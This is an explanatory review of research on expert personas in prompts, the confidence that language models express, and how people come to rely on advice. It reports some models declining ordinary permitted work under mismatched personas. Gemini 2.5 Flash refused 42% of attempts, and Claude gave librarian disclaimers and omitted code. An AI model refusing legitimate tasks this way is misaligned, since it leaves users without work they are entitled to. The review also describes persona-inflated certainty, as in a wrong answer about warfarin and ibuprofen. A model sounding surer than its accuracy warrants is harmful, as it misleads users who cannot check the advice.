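# Expert personas, expressed confidence and user deference to language-model advice

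## Expert personas, confidence and reliance: terms and measures

An expert persona is an instruction, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", that tells a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT) to answer as a professional or specialist. Developers and users write them hoping for better answers. But a persona may make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate, and people who cannot check the advice may follow it because of how it sounds or who seems to be giving it.

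Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. It generally isn't, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A model could give the wrong answer plainly, as in "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin." It could hedge, as in "You can probably take ibuprofen with warfarin, but I'm not sure." Or it could answer in a specialist's voice, as in "As a cardiologist I see this often. Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin." All three answers are equally wrong, but they differ in how much reason they give the reader to ask a pharmacist.

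The example raises four separate questions:

- Does an expert persona change how confident a model's answers sound?
- Does it change how often they are right?
- If the content stays the same, does more confident wording make people trust it more?
- Does a specialist label, meaning what users hear about the adviser ("AI nurse", say), change their trust even when every word of the answer is identical?

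Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a persona could raise the confidence scores that a model reports to researchers without changing anything a user reads. A company could also write "AI cardiologist" at the top of a chat window without giving the model a persona. To show that personas lead users into bad decisions, researchers have to show that the persona instruction changes the model's wording, that the wording makes users trust the model more, and that this trust leads them to make wrong choices.

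### Personas and labels

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of techniques for instructing models, uses the terms role prompting and persona prompting for assigning a model a role, such as Madonna or a travel writer. A language model produces an answer by continuing the text it is given, and a persona is part of that text. A chatbot's developer can put a persona in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before anything the user types and normally hidden from the user. If the system prompt contains "You are an experienced cardiologist" and the user asks about warfarin, the answer depends on both. Users can also type a persona into their own message, in which case they know it is there.

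The persona instruction gives the model no new knowledge of pharmacology. It might still affect accuracy, since a model trained on both clinical guidelines and internet forums could draw more on the guidelines after a medical cue. Schulhoff and colleagues allow that roles may improve accuracy on some tests, but they present them largely as a way to improve writing and style, and they note that a role can have much the same effect as a direct instruction about tone. This is the source of the suspicion that a persona may change little besides tone.

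A label instead affects the reader. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) described one adviser to participants as an "AI nurse" custom-trained to simulate a health professional, and another as ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. A real product may well combine a medical persona with a medical label, but researchers have to separate them to find out which one matters.

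### Expressed confidence and calibration

A model can express confidence as a number ("I am 90% sure") or through wording. The number, which researchers call verbalized confidence, is easy to score, but Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that users rarely ask for one. In practice, users see confidence expressed through wording, above all hedges, which *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". A caveat adds a warning or condition without softening the main claim. For example, "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, but call your doctor if you notice unusual bruising" sounds careful, but it still states without hedging that the combination is fine.

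Researchers must convert wording to a number before they can compare it with accuracy, and the conversion is messy. Tao and colleagues paid online workers to score 10,000 uncertain sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence. They kept only scores close to the average given by workers who had reliably followed the instructions. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, and only 1,622 sentences still had three or more. Some of the discarded scores were careless, but others presumably reflected real disagreement about how sure someone is when they write "I believe".

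Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model says 80% on a hundred questions and gets eighty of them right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

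ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Take twenty answers from an imaginary model:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.20. If a persona raises the model's stated confidence by ten points every time without changing its answers, the gaps become 0.40, 0.20 and zero, and the ECE rises to 0.25 while accuracy stays the same. Calibration in the bottom group improves because the model had been underconfident there. If the model had been underconfident throughout, the same persona would have lowered the ECE. Whether higher confidence improves or worsens calibration therefore depends on where the model started. The formula ignores the direction of each gap,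 so readers of a study that reports only ECE cannot tell whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Small samples also add noise. In a group of five answers, one answer changing from right to wrong, or the reverse, shifts accuracy by twenty points.

ECE also doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which a user might care about more. A model that stated 60% confidence for each of these twenty answers would have an ECE of zero, since twelve of the twenty are right, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Tao and colleagues therefore report a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the table scores exactly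 0.5, with or without the persona, because six in ten of its answers are right at every confidence level it states.

### Measuring reliance

Psychologists mostly use the judge-advisor design to find out whether advice changes decisions. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits the design to Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the judge, answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell a person who followed the advice from one who would have said the same thing anyway.

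For numerical questions the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a participant guesses that two cities lie 400 km apart, the adviser says 600, and the participant settles on 480, the participant has moved 80 km of a possible 200, which gives a weight of advice of 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and put the typical weight at around 0.3. They regard that as too low in most cases, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one, which would make 0.5 a sensible weight.

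The number measures how much the advice influenced the participant, but not whether the participant was right to follow it. If the cities are really 620 km apart, the participant above gave the advice too little weight, but if they are 390 km apart, the participant should have ignored it. Experimenters can detect overreliance, which means following wrong advice, only when they know which advice was wrong.

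A mean weight can also hide how people used the advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the case of someone who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and accepts it fully on the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.3, yet this person never moved 30% of the way. That could matter a lot for medical advice, since being slightly influenced and being completely persuaded three times in ten are different problems. A low weight need not mean distrust, either. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people discount advice partly because they feel sure of their own first answer. Some researchers, including Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) in *Cheap talk and credibility*, use absolute values in the numerator and denominator, so a participant who moves away from the advice, from 400 km to 320 km, scores the same 0.4 as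 one who moves an equal distance towards it.

Many questions that people bring to a chatbot require them to choose between options, such as going to the emergency room or staying at home, rather than estimate a number. For these questions, researchers count how many people switch answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses questions with two possible answers and records both whether a person's final answer matches the adviser's and how much the person's confidence shifts.

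Many studies ask people what they think of the advice without measuring whether it changes their answers. Landrum and colleagues had participants rate the advice's credibility from 1 to 5, then say, from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", whether the patient in a fictional conversation should take it. Neither response has consequences for the participant, and the second is about what someone else should do. Asking participants what they would do themselves comes a little closer to measuring behaviour, but they are still only predicting their actions.

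Love and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's reported trust in a machine was a poor guide to how much they used it. Sah and colleagues compared ratings with changes in estimates from the same people and found a correlation of 0.44 in one experiment and 0.20 in the next. The lower figure means that ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in behaviour. They acknowledge that the correlation may be weak partly because of noise, since a weight of advice based on a handful of questions is a rough measure. Still, a label or a change in wording may affect trust ratings without affecting decisions, or vice versa.

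### Source credibility and the confidence heuristic

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether people judge a message by its source. They gave Yale students booklets of four short articles on disputes of the day, such as whether a practicable atomic submarine was possible yet. Everyone who got a given version of an article read the same text, and only the source named at the end varied. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. Opinions moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. Scores on a four-question quiz about the facts were about the same (3.36 and 3.26 right), so the source affected whether students accepted an article's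 position but not how much they learned from it.

The study was small, with 61 students in the main comparison, and the effect varied widely by topic. It was 36% against zero for the submarines, and slightly reversed for an article on the future of cinemas. Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, until the two were about level. Hovland and Weiss thought that people had stopped connecting the content with its source. Because they had no neutral source to compare against, they could not be sure whether the trusted names had raised agreement or the distrusted ones had lowered it, though they leaned towards the second. Anyone who tests an "AI nurse" against some other label has the same problem.

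Bailey and colleagues include a neutral group for comparison. Across their datasets, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Relative to the neutral group, good descriptions therefore had a larger effect (11 points) than bad ones (5 points). However, the high-quality group includes averages of many people's guesses as well as experts, so credentials alone don't explain the 11-point difference.

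The confidence heuristic is a shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often correct. Price and Stone (2004) named it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, which reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought that adviser knew more. According to Wake Forest University (2001), two thirds would rather hire the overconfident adviser. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct forecasts students believed an adviser had made.

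The stock task may exaggerate the preference for confident advisers. A stock either rises or doesn't, so an adviser who said 90% before a rise was closer to the truth than one who said 60%, and some of the preference could be fair credit for committing. Sah and colleagues raise this objection and therefore use a different task. The heuristic also isn't universal. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation left little doubt.

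Following the more confident adviser is often a sensible rule of thumb. If advisers are sincere and have some idea of what they know, the more confident ones will be right more often. In many earlier experiments, advisers expressed the confidence they felt, and it did correlate with accuracy, so people who followed the confident adviser may have been acting rationally. The rule becomes unreliable when advisers can easily sound more confident than they are. A salesperson on commission can sound certain about anything, and one sentence in a system prompt can make a language model sound like an authority. If every answer sounds certain, certainty doesn't help the listener judge which answers are right.

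The risk of being caught in an error normally keeps confident advisers honest. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had college students judge witnesses. According to The Psychologist, the students at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than a hesitant one, but this reversed when they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people take confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well a particular person's confidence matches their accuracy. Using that evidence takes effort. In a later experiment described in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, adults preferred a witness who had been confident only when right, whereas five- and six-year-olds and distracted adults preferred one who had been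 confident throughout.

Sah and colleagues tested whether feedback on advisers' accuracy changes how much people rely on advisers' confidence. Participants, nearly all students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from fictional advisers who were either about 95% or about 30% confident. The experimenters set accuracy separately, so confidence carried no information about it. When participants learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, they gave confident but wrong advisers the lowest credibility ratings, and how much they moved their estimates depended on the adviser's accuracy, with no significant effect of confidence. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers' estimates and 60% of the way towards unconfident advisers' estimates, whether or not the advice was right.

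In a third version, participants could buy feedback each round for one lottery ticket. When the adviser sounded unsure, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% when the adviser sounded confident.

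## Confidence estimates under expert and layperson personas

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether personas change a model's confidence. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in the first half of 2024, to estimate their own scores on science questions, and then the scores of an expert, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. The models' estimates rose for the expert and fell for the layperson, although they answered about the same share of questions correctly in every role. Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas can easily manipulate models into inflated confidence, but their prompts support only a weaker claim.

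### Answer-Free Confidence Estimation

The usual way to get verbalized confidence is to ask for an answer and a confidence score in the same prompt. Models tend to respond with something between 80% and 100%, however hard the question is. Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging one's chances, so they separated the two tasks. Their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), has three steps:

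1. Give the model ten multiple-choice questions and ask only for the letter of each answer. The share of correct letters is its accuracy.
2. In a separate prompt, show the same ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering them. That number divided by ten is its confidence.
3. Repeat this for many batches and compute the ECE.

The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The hardest came from GPQA, whose questions people with PhDs or studying for one wrote. Each combination of subject and level had 100 to 340 questions, so some averages are based on only about ten estimates.

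Asking for answers and a score estimate in separate prompts reduced GPT-4o's overconfidence on GPQA chemistry from 30 percentage points to 13. When the model answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same prompt, it expected to get 69% right on average and got 39%. With separate prompts, it expected 51% and got 38%.

The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations, in percentage points, worked out from the paper's results for each subject.

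| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then an estimated score | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages differ from the published ones because the paper's table swaps GPT-4o's and Claude's values in the average column. The averages here match the results for individual subjects, and an appendix table repeats GPT-4o's subject results, so the mistake is in the published averages. Xu and colleagues repeat it in the text, where they report that AFCE cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4% compared with the plain prompt. That figure is Claude's improvement, while GPT-4o's average ECE fell by about 43%, from 23.2 to 13.2. AFCE still had the lowest average ECE of all the methods they tried on each of the three models.

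The paper also reports an ECE of 6 points for GPT-4o with AFCE on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. This figure cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. With AFCE, average confidence was 25% and accuracy was 36%, a gap of 11 points. With the plain prompt, average confidence was 87% and accuracy was 31%, so AFCE is still a large improvement, though it made the model underconfident instead of overconfident.

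The same thing happens on easy questions. Llama got about 90% of the college biology questions right with either method, but its ECE on them rose from 1.4 to 17.1 under AFCE. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make models underconfident on easier material. With five questions per prompt instead of ten, GPT-4o's average ECE under AFCE rose from 13.2 to 17.2, a difference they describe as not substantial.

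The main limitation for someone who wants advice is that AFCE measures a forecast about a set of questions. An estimate of six correct answers out of ten doesn't indicate which six are correct, and a person who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin needs to know whether one particular answer is right. Llama and Claude also gave fairly similar estimates for easy and hard questions, and only GPT-4o's estimates followed its accuracy to any real extent.

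### The overplacement score

Xu and colleagues used AFCE for the persona experiment and summarized the results with an overplacement score:

overplacement = (confidence as the persona − accuracy as the persona) − (confidence as itself − accuracy as itself)

Here is an invented example, with scores out of ten:

| Role | Estimated score | Actual score | Gap | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 7 | 6 | +1 | |
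| Expert | 9 | 6 | +3 | +2 |
| Layperson | 4 | 6 | −2 | −3 |

The actual score is the same in every row, so it cancels out, and the overplacement score is the model's estimate for the other person minus its estimate for itself: 9 − 7 for the expert and 4 − 7 for the layperson. The name is a little confusing because overplacement in psychology usually means overrating yourself compared with others, whereas this score is positive when the model rates the other person above itself.

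All three models had clearly positive scores for the expert and negative ones for the layperson. The randomly chosen person also scored well below the model itself for GPT-4o and Llama, but roughly level with it for Claude. The paper shows these results in bar charts and has no table of confidence or accuracy by persona.

The direction of the confidence effect seems clear for these models, but the evidence that accuracy stayed the same is weaker. Xu and colleagues call accuracy "relatively consistent" across personas without reporting a statistical test. They also allowed only option letters as answers, which gave the models little opportunity to reason before answering. A persona might change answers by changing that reasoning. Researchers at the Wharton School have tested accuracy under personas more directly.

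### Whose confidence the estimate describes

A bigger problem is that the main text describes the model as adopting a persona and then estimating its confidence, but under the prompts printed in the paper's appendix, the model estimates somebody else's score. When the models answered questions, the prompt included "You are a" followed by the role. When they estimated scores, the prompt described someone called A as an expert or a layman in the subject, and the models had to estimate how many questions A could answer correctly.

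That forecast could be sensible. A physicist should do better than a layperson on graduate-level physics, and a layperson who guesses among four options will get about a quarter right. A model that predicts nine out of ten for the physicist and three for the layperson may be right about both. In an experiment with human participants, researchers can check such predictions against the scores other people got. Xu and colleagues check them against the score the model got while playing the part. If the model predicts nine for an expert and then gets six in that role, the gap may only show that the persona didn't give the model an expert's ability. It doesn't show how certain the model was of its own answers.

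A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the model's own confidence. The prompt told the model that it was a person of a given race, gender and age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer correctly. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every group, and their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates stayed close to its accuracy throughout. So a persona addressed to the model can lower its estimate, at least in some models, but it is unclear whether "you" refers to the model or the persona. The details are also uncertain, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than those of other races, while its results section describes Llama as especially underconfident with Asian personas.

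In an earlier experiment, telling a model to be confident or cautious had almost no effect on the confidence it stated in an answer it had just given. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, began a prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", then asked the June 2023 version of ChatGPT to think step by step, answer, and state its confidence in the answer. The two versions of the prompt produced nearly the same spread of confidence scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.274 for the confident version and 0.281 for the cautious one. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.57 and 0.59, both only a little better than chance.

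If an instruction about attitude were enough to inflate stated confidence, this experiment should have shown it, but there are some reasons why it might not have. ChatGPT usually stated at least 80% anyway, so the word "confident" could not raise the scores much, although "cautious" could have lowered them a lot. The model also reasoned through each problem first, and its reasoning may have influenced the score more than one adjective at the top of the prompt did. Xiong and colleagues also tried this on only one model, which is now old.

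The instructions also differ in what they describe. Calling GPT confident describes its temperament and implies nothing about what it knows, whereas "an expert in physics" mostly describes someone's knowledge. If models base their estimates on what the person in the prompt would know, the expert label should change the number and the word "confident" shouldn't, which fits both results. This explanation can only be tentative, because the two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the models, the wording, whether an answer came first, and whether there was one question or ten.

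A later study, *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that temperament can affect confidence after all. Five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated how relevant documents were to search queries and stated their confidence in each rating from 0 to 100. They did so first with no personality instruction, then with instructions for high or low levels of five standard personality traits. Instructions for high neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, reduced overconfidence but also made models less confident when they were right. Instructions for high conscientiousness made them more confident when right but did little to reduce their confidence when wrong. Instructions for low conscientiousness gave the best balance between high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong.

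Chen and colleagues built their personality instructions in several rounds, which may be why they found an effect where a single adjective had none. Their personas also changed the answers. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step on one of the collections, an instruction to be disagreeable raised its agreement with human raters from 0.275 to 0.308, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the stable accuracy in the science experiment. A personality can make a rater stricter, which partly determines what the rater judges relevant but doesn't help with calculating the mass of a particle.

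No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of experts and laypeople on newer models, so nobody knows whether the models of 2026 show the same pattern. A repeat would need fairly few resources. Researchers could tell a model that it is an expert in physics, have it answer a question, and ask how likely that answer is to be right, then do the same without the persona. This would avoid the ambiguity about A and show whether the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones any better with the persona.

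### Why a persona could change confidence but not knowledge

If an expert persona does raise a model's stated confidence in its answers, research on how personas work suggests why its accuracy might stay the same. During its initial training, a model learns from text by many kinds of speakers, and later training makes one role, the helpful assistant, its default. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that the other roles remain available and that a system prompt can bring them out. They cite work that links personas to particular directions in a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Other characters can also influence the assistant role itself. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training a model on stories about human characters gave its assistant some of their traits. If experts in the training text usually sound sure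 of themselves, an instruction to be an expert could make the model sound surer without giving it more knowledge of the subject.

Giving a model a role doesn't remove its knowledge. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of 10 or 11 who might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades four to six got 68.7% of the questions right. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scoring highest. The test measures reading more than stored facts, since the answers depend on a text in the prompt. But *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models given a persona also struggle to "unknow" information. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it competence leakage when a model playing a young learner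 uses knowledge that the learner wouldn't have.

This may explain the layperson results. The models' estimates of how badly a layperson would do on the science questions were probably reasonable, but the models couldn't or didn't do that badly when they played one. The overplacement score counts the difference as misjudged confidence, although it could equally be a failure to imitate a layperson.

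Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied the activations of models playing historical figures such as Darwin. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score whether a statement is true. Then they gave the models false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time they asked, but it changed the probe's scores little. Even extra training on 300 in-character examples moved the scores of the false claims only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

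The prompts had some effect on the probe's scores, which fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may track something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the models could state a character's beliefs while their internal representation of the facts stayed mostly the same. A model playing an expert could similarly express the expert's confidence without much change in its internal confidence estimate, though this experiment was about facts and didn't test confidence.

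Other work suggests that a model's stated confidence is partly separate from its internal estimate of its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations contain a fairly good estimate of how often the model would get a question right, even when nobody has asked about confidence. The activations also encode the confidence the model will state, but in a nearly perpendicular direction, so one can change a lot while the other hardly changes. The researchers could raise or lower the stated confidence by shifting activations along this second direction. If an expert persona shifted them the same way, stated confidence would rise while the internal estimate stayed about the same. That would explain the result that Xu and colleagues report, but the 2026 study didn't involve personas.

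*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will stand by an answer or decline to give one than of whether the answer is correct. An expert persona might therefore raise stated confidence by making the model more willing to commit to an answer.

Models also seem to favour answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers attributed to the model with their confidence in answers attributed to the user. Models were better calibrated on the user's answers because they were overconfident in their own. This may partly explain why AFCE works, since it asks for an estimate when there is no answer to favour, but Xu and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

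But leaving out the answer also removes what a model normally uses to judge its confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model a question with its own earlier answer, then asked for its confidence. The activations at the line break right after the answer already encoded that confidence, before the model had to state it. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a question where the model had been unsure, its stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer were unchanged. They concluded that the model evaluates how well an answer fits the question as it produces the answer, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence.

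An AFCE prompt contains no answer to evaluate, so the model has to base its estimate on the questions and, in the persona experiment, on the description of A. The models may therefore have raised their estimates for an expert without using the process that would determine their confidence in an answer they gave to a user.

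## Accuracy under expert personas: science questions and clinical triage

Higher confidence would be justified if an expert persona also made a model more accurate. Researchers have found little sign that expert personas reliably improve accuracy on exam questions. In emergency triage, one study found that they raised accuracy by up to 20 points but lowered it on routine cases.

### Exam questions in science and law

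Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to give a model a role, such as tax analyst or Python developer. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether assigning a role improves accuracy in six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Their first set of questions was GPQA Diamond, 198 of the PhD-level science questions in GPQA. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of them right, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web. The second set was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing gets about 10% right.

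One of the twelve prompts had no persona. Eight described a world-class expert in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three described a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Models often give different answers to the same hard question, so the researchers asked every question 25 times with each prompt.

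Basil and colleagues found that no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the persona's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). They treat this as a quirk of that model, but it could also be chance, since they compared dozens of combinations of prompt and model with the baseline.

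On MMLU-Pro, expert personas gave no significant improvement in five of the six models, and the researchers counted nine significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did modestly better with five expert personas. The engineering expert, for example, added 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8). Subject knowledge can't fully explain this, because the test covered only three subjects, so at least two of the five experts came from other fields. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

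The report is better at ruling out large gains than small ones. The two intervals above extend about six or seven points either side of the estimate. Running each question 25 times gives a better estimate of how a model does on that question, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of questions. If the other intervals are similar, a true gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. A true gain of ten points would usually have been visible, so for most of these models, better accuracy probably couldn't justify a ten-point rise in confidence.

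For their baseline, Basil and colleagues used the usual GPQA system prompt, which already describes the model as "a very intelligent assistant". They were therefore testing whether a specialist role adds anything to a general instruction to be clever.

Some personas also made a model much better at one question and much worse at another, which average accuracy doesn't show. Someone with a single question can't know in advance whether a persona will make the answer to it better or worse.

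### Roles that lower accuracy

Low-knowledge personas affected accuracy more than expert ones. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the toddler prompt lowered accuracy in four of the six models. On GPQA Diamond, all three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson prompts lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. The report's summary calls these losses consistent, which slightly overstates the pattern because the young child persona improved one model's accuracy.

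The drop in accuracy under layperson personas complicates the earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that models answered about as well when playing a layperson as when playing an expert. If the layperson role makes some models less accurate, a lower confidence estimate in that role is partly justified. An expert role doesn't seem to make models more accurate, presumably because it adds no knowledge.

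A persona can make a model more likely to commit to an answer, but one with expertise in the wrong field can stop it from answering. When the persona's expertise didn't fit the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, or 42%. It typically responded that it lacked the relevant expertise, although the persona hadn't changed the model's knowledge.

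A persona can also lower the performance of newer models. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts at each of twelve programming tasks. One system prompt contained the biography of a research librarian and didn't say whether she would write code. With this persona, the share of automated tests that Claude's code passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. In 55 of 60 responses, Claude included a disclaimer, such as that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve responses contained no code. If those 12 all scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 0.84, and refusals caused roughly two thirds of the drop. GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers, and its score barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95.

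Salomon and colleagues noticed the disclaimers only after reading the responses, so they call this part of the study exploratory. Neither of their software-engineer personas improved either model's score, but both models already passed more than 90% of the tests without a persona, which left little room for improvement.

### Other factual tests

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, argue that a model should do its best without a persona, and that an expert persona should at least do no harm. They call the difference it makes the expertise advantage:

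expertise advantage = score with the expert persona − score without a persona

One study measured the advantage of expert personas for nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the advantage was positive or not statistically significant on 78% to 100% of tasks. Because these percentages count "no detectable difference" as a success, they sound more favourable than the Wharton result.

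Some personas were specific to the question, such as an expert in ancient history or, more narrowly, in Minoan civilization. With the first degree of specialization, Llama 3.1 70B did significantly better on 37% of tasks and significantly worse on none. With the narrowest experts, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Across all the models, accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points with each step towards a narrower specialty and 0.2 points with each step towards the question's own field. These effects are real but tiny, and could justify only a very small increase in confidence.

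Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and some of these details lowered performance by almost 30 points. A persona can therefore affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to expertise.

This may help to explain the larger losses that Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found on MMLU in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. In their main comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal one such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a longer one of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words). They also compared the persona they matched to each subject area with the average of all twelve personas in the study, which included a storyteller and a safety monitor.

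| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average of twelve personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The last two are small models trained on the reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. In every model, the matched persona lowered accuracy about as much as an average persona did, within three points. This suggests that the drop came mostly from the extra text or the role-playing, whatever the role.

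Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The "expert" persona was only a description of a capable, helpful assistant, because Hu and colleagues had no social science persona. This description probably did not erase the model's knowledge of social science. Hu and colleagues scored the models by checking which of the letters A to D they gave the highest probability, without having them write out an answer. A model that always ranked the same letter highest would score about as badly as Llama did, so the persona may have disrupted Llama's choice of letter more than its knowledge.

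Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that personas push a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, which would help with tone and format but lower exam scores. Their system, PRISM, learns which requests benefit from a persona and uses one only for those. But the claim about instructions doesn't fit well with newer evidence. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that personas made eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 to 30 points worse at obeying explicit constraints such as word limits.

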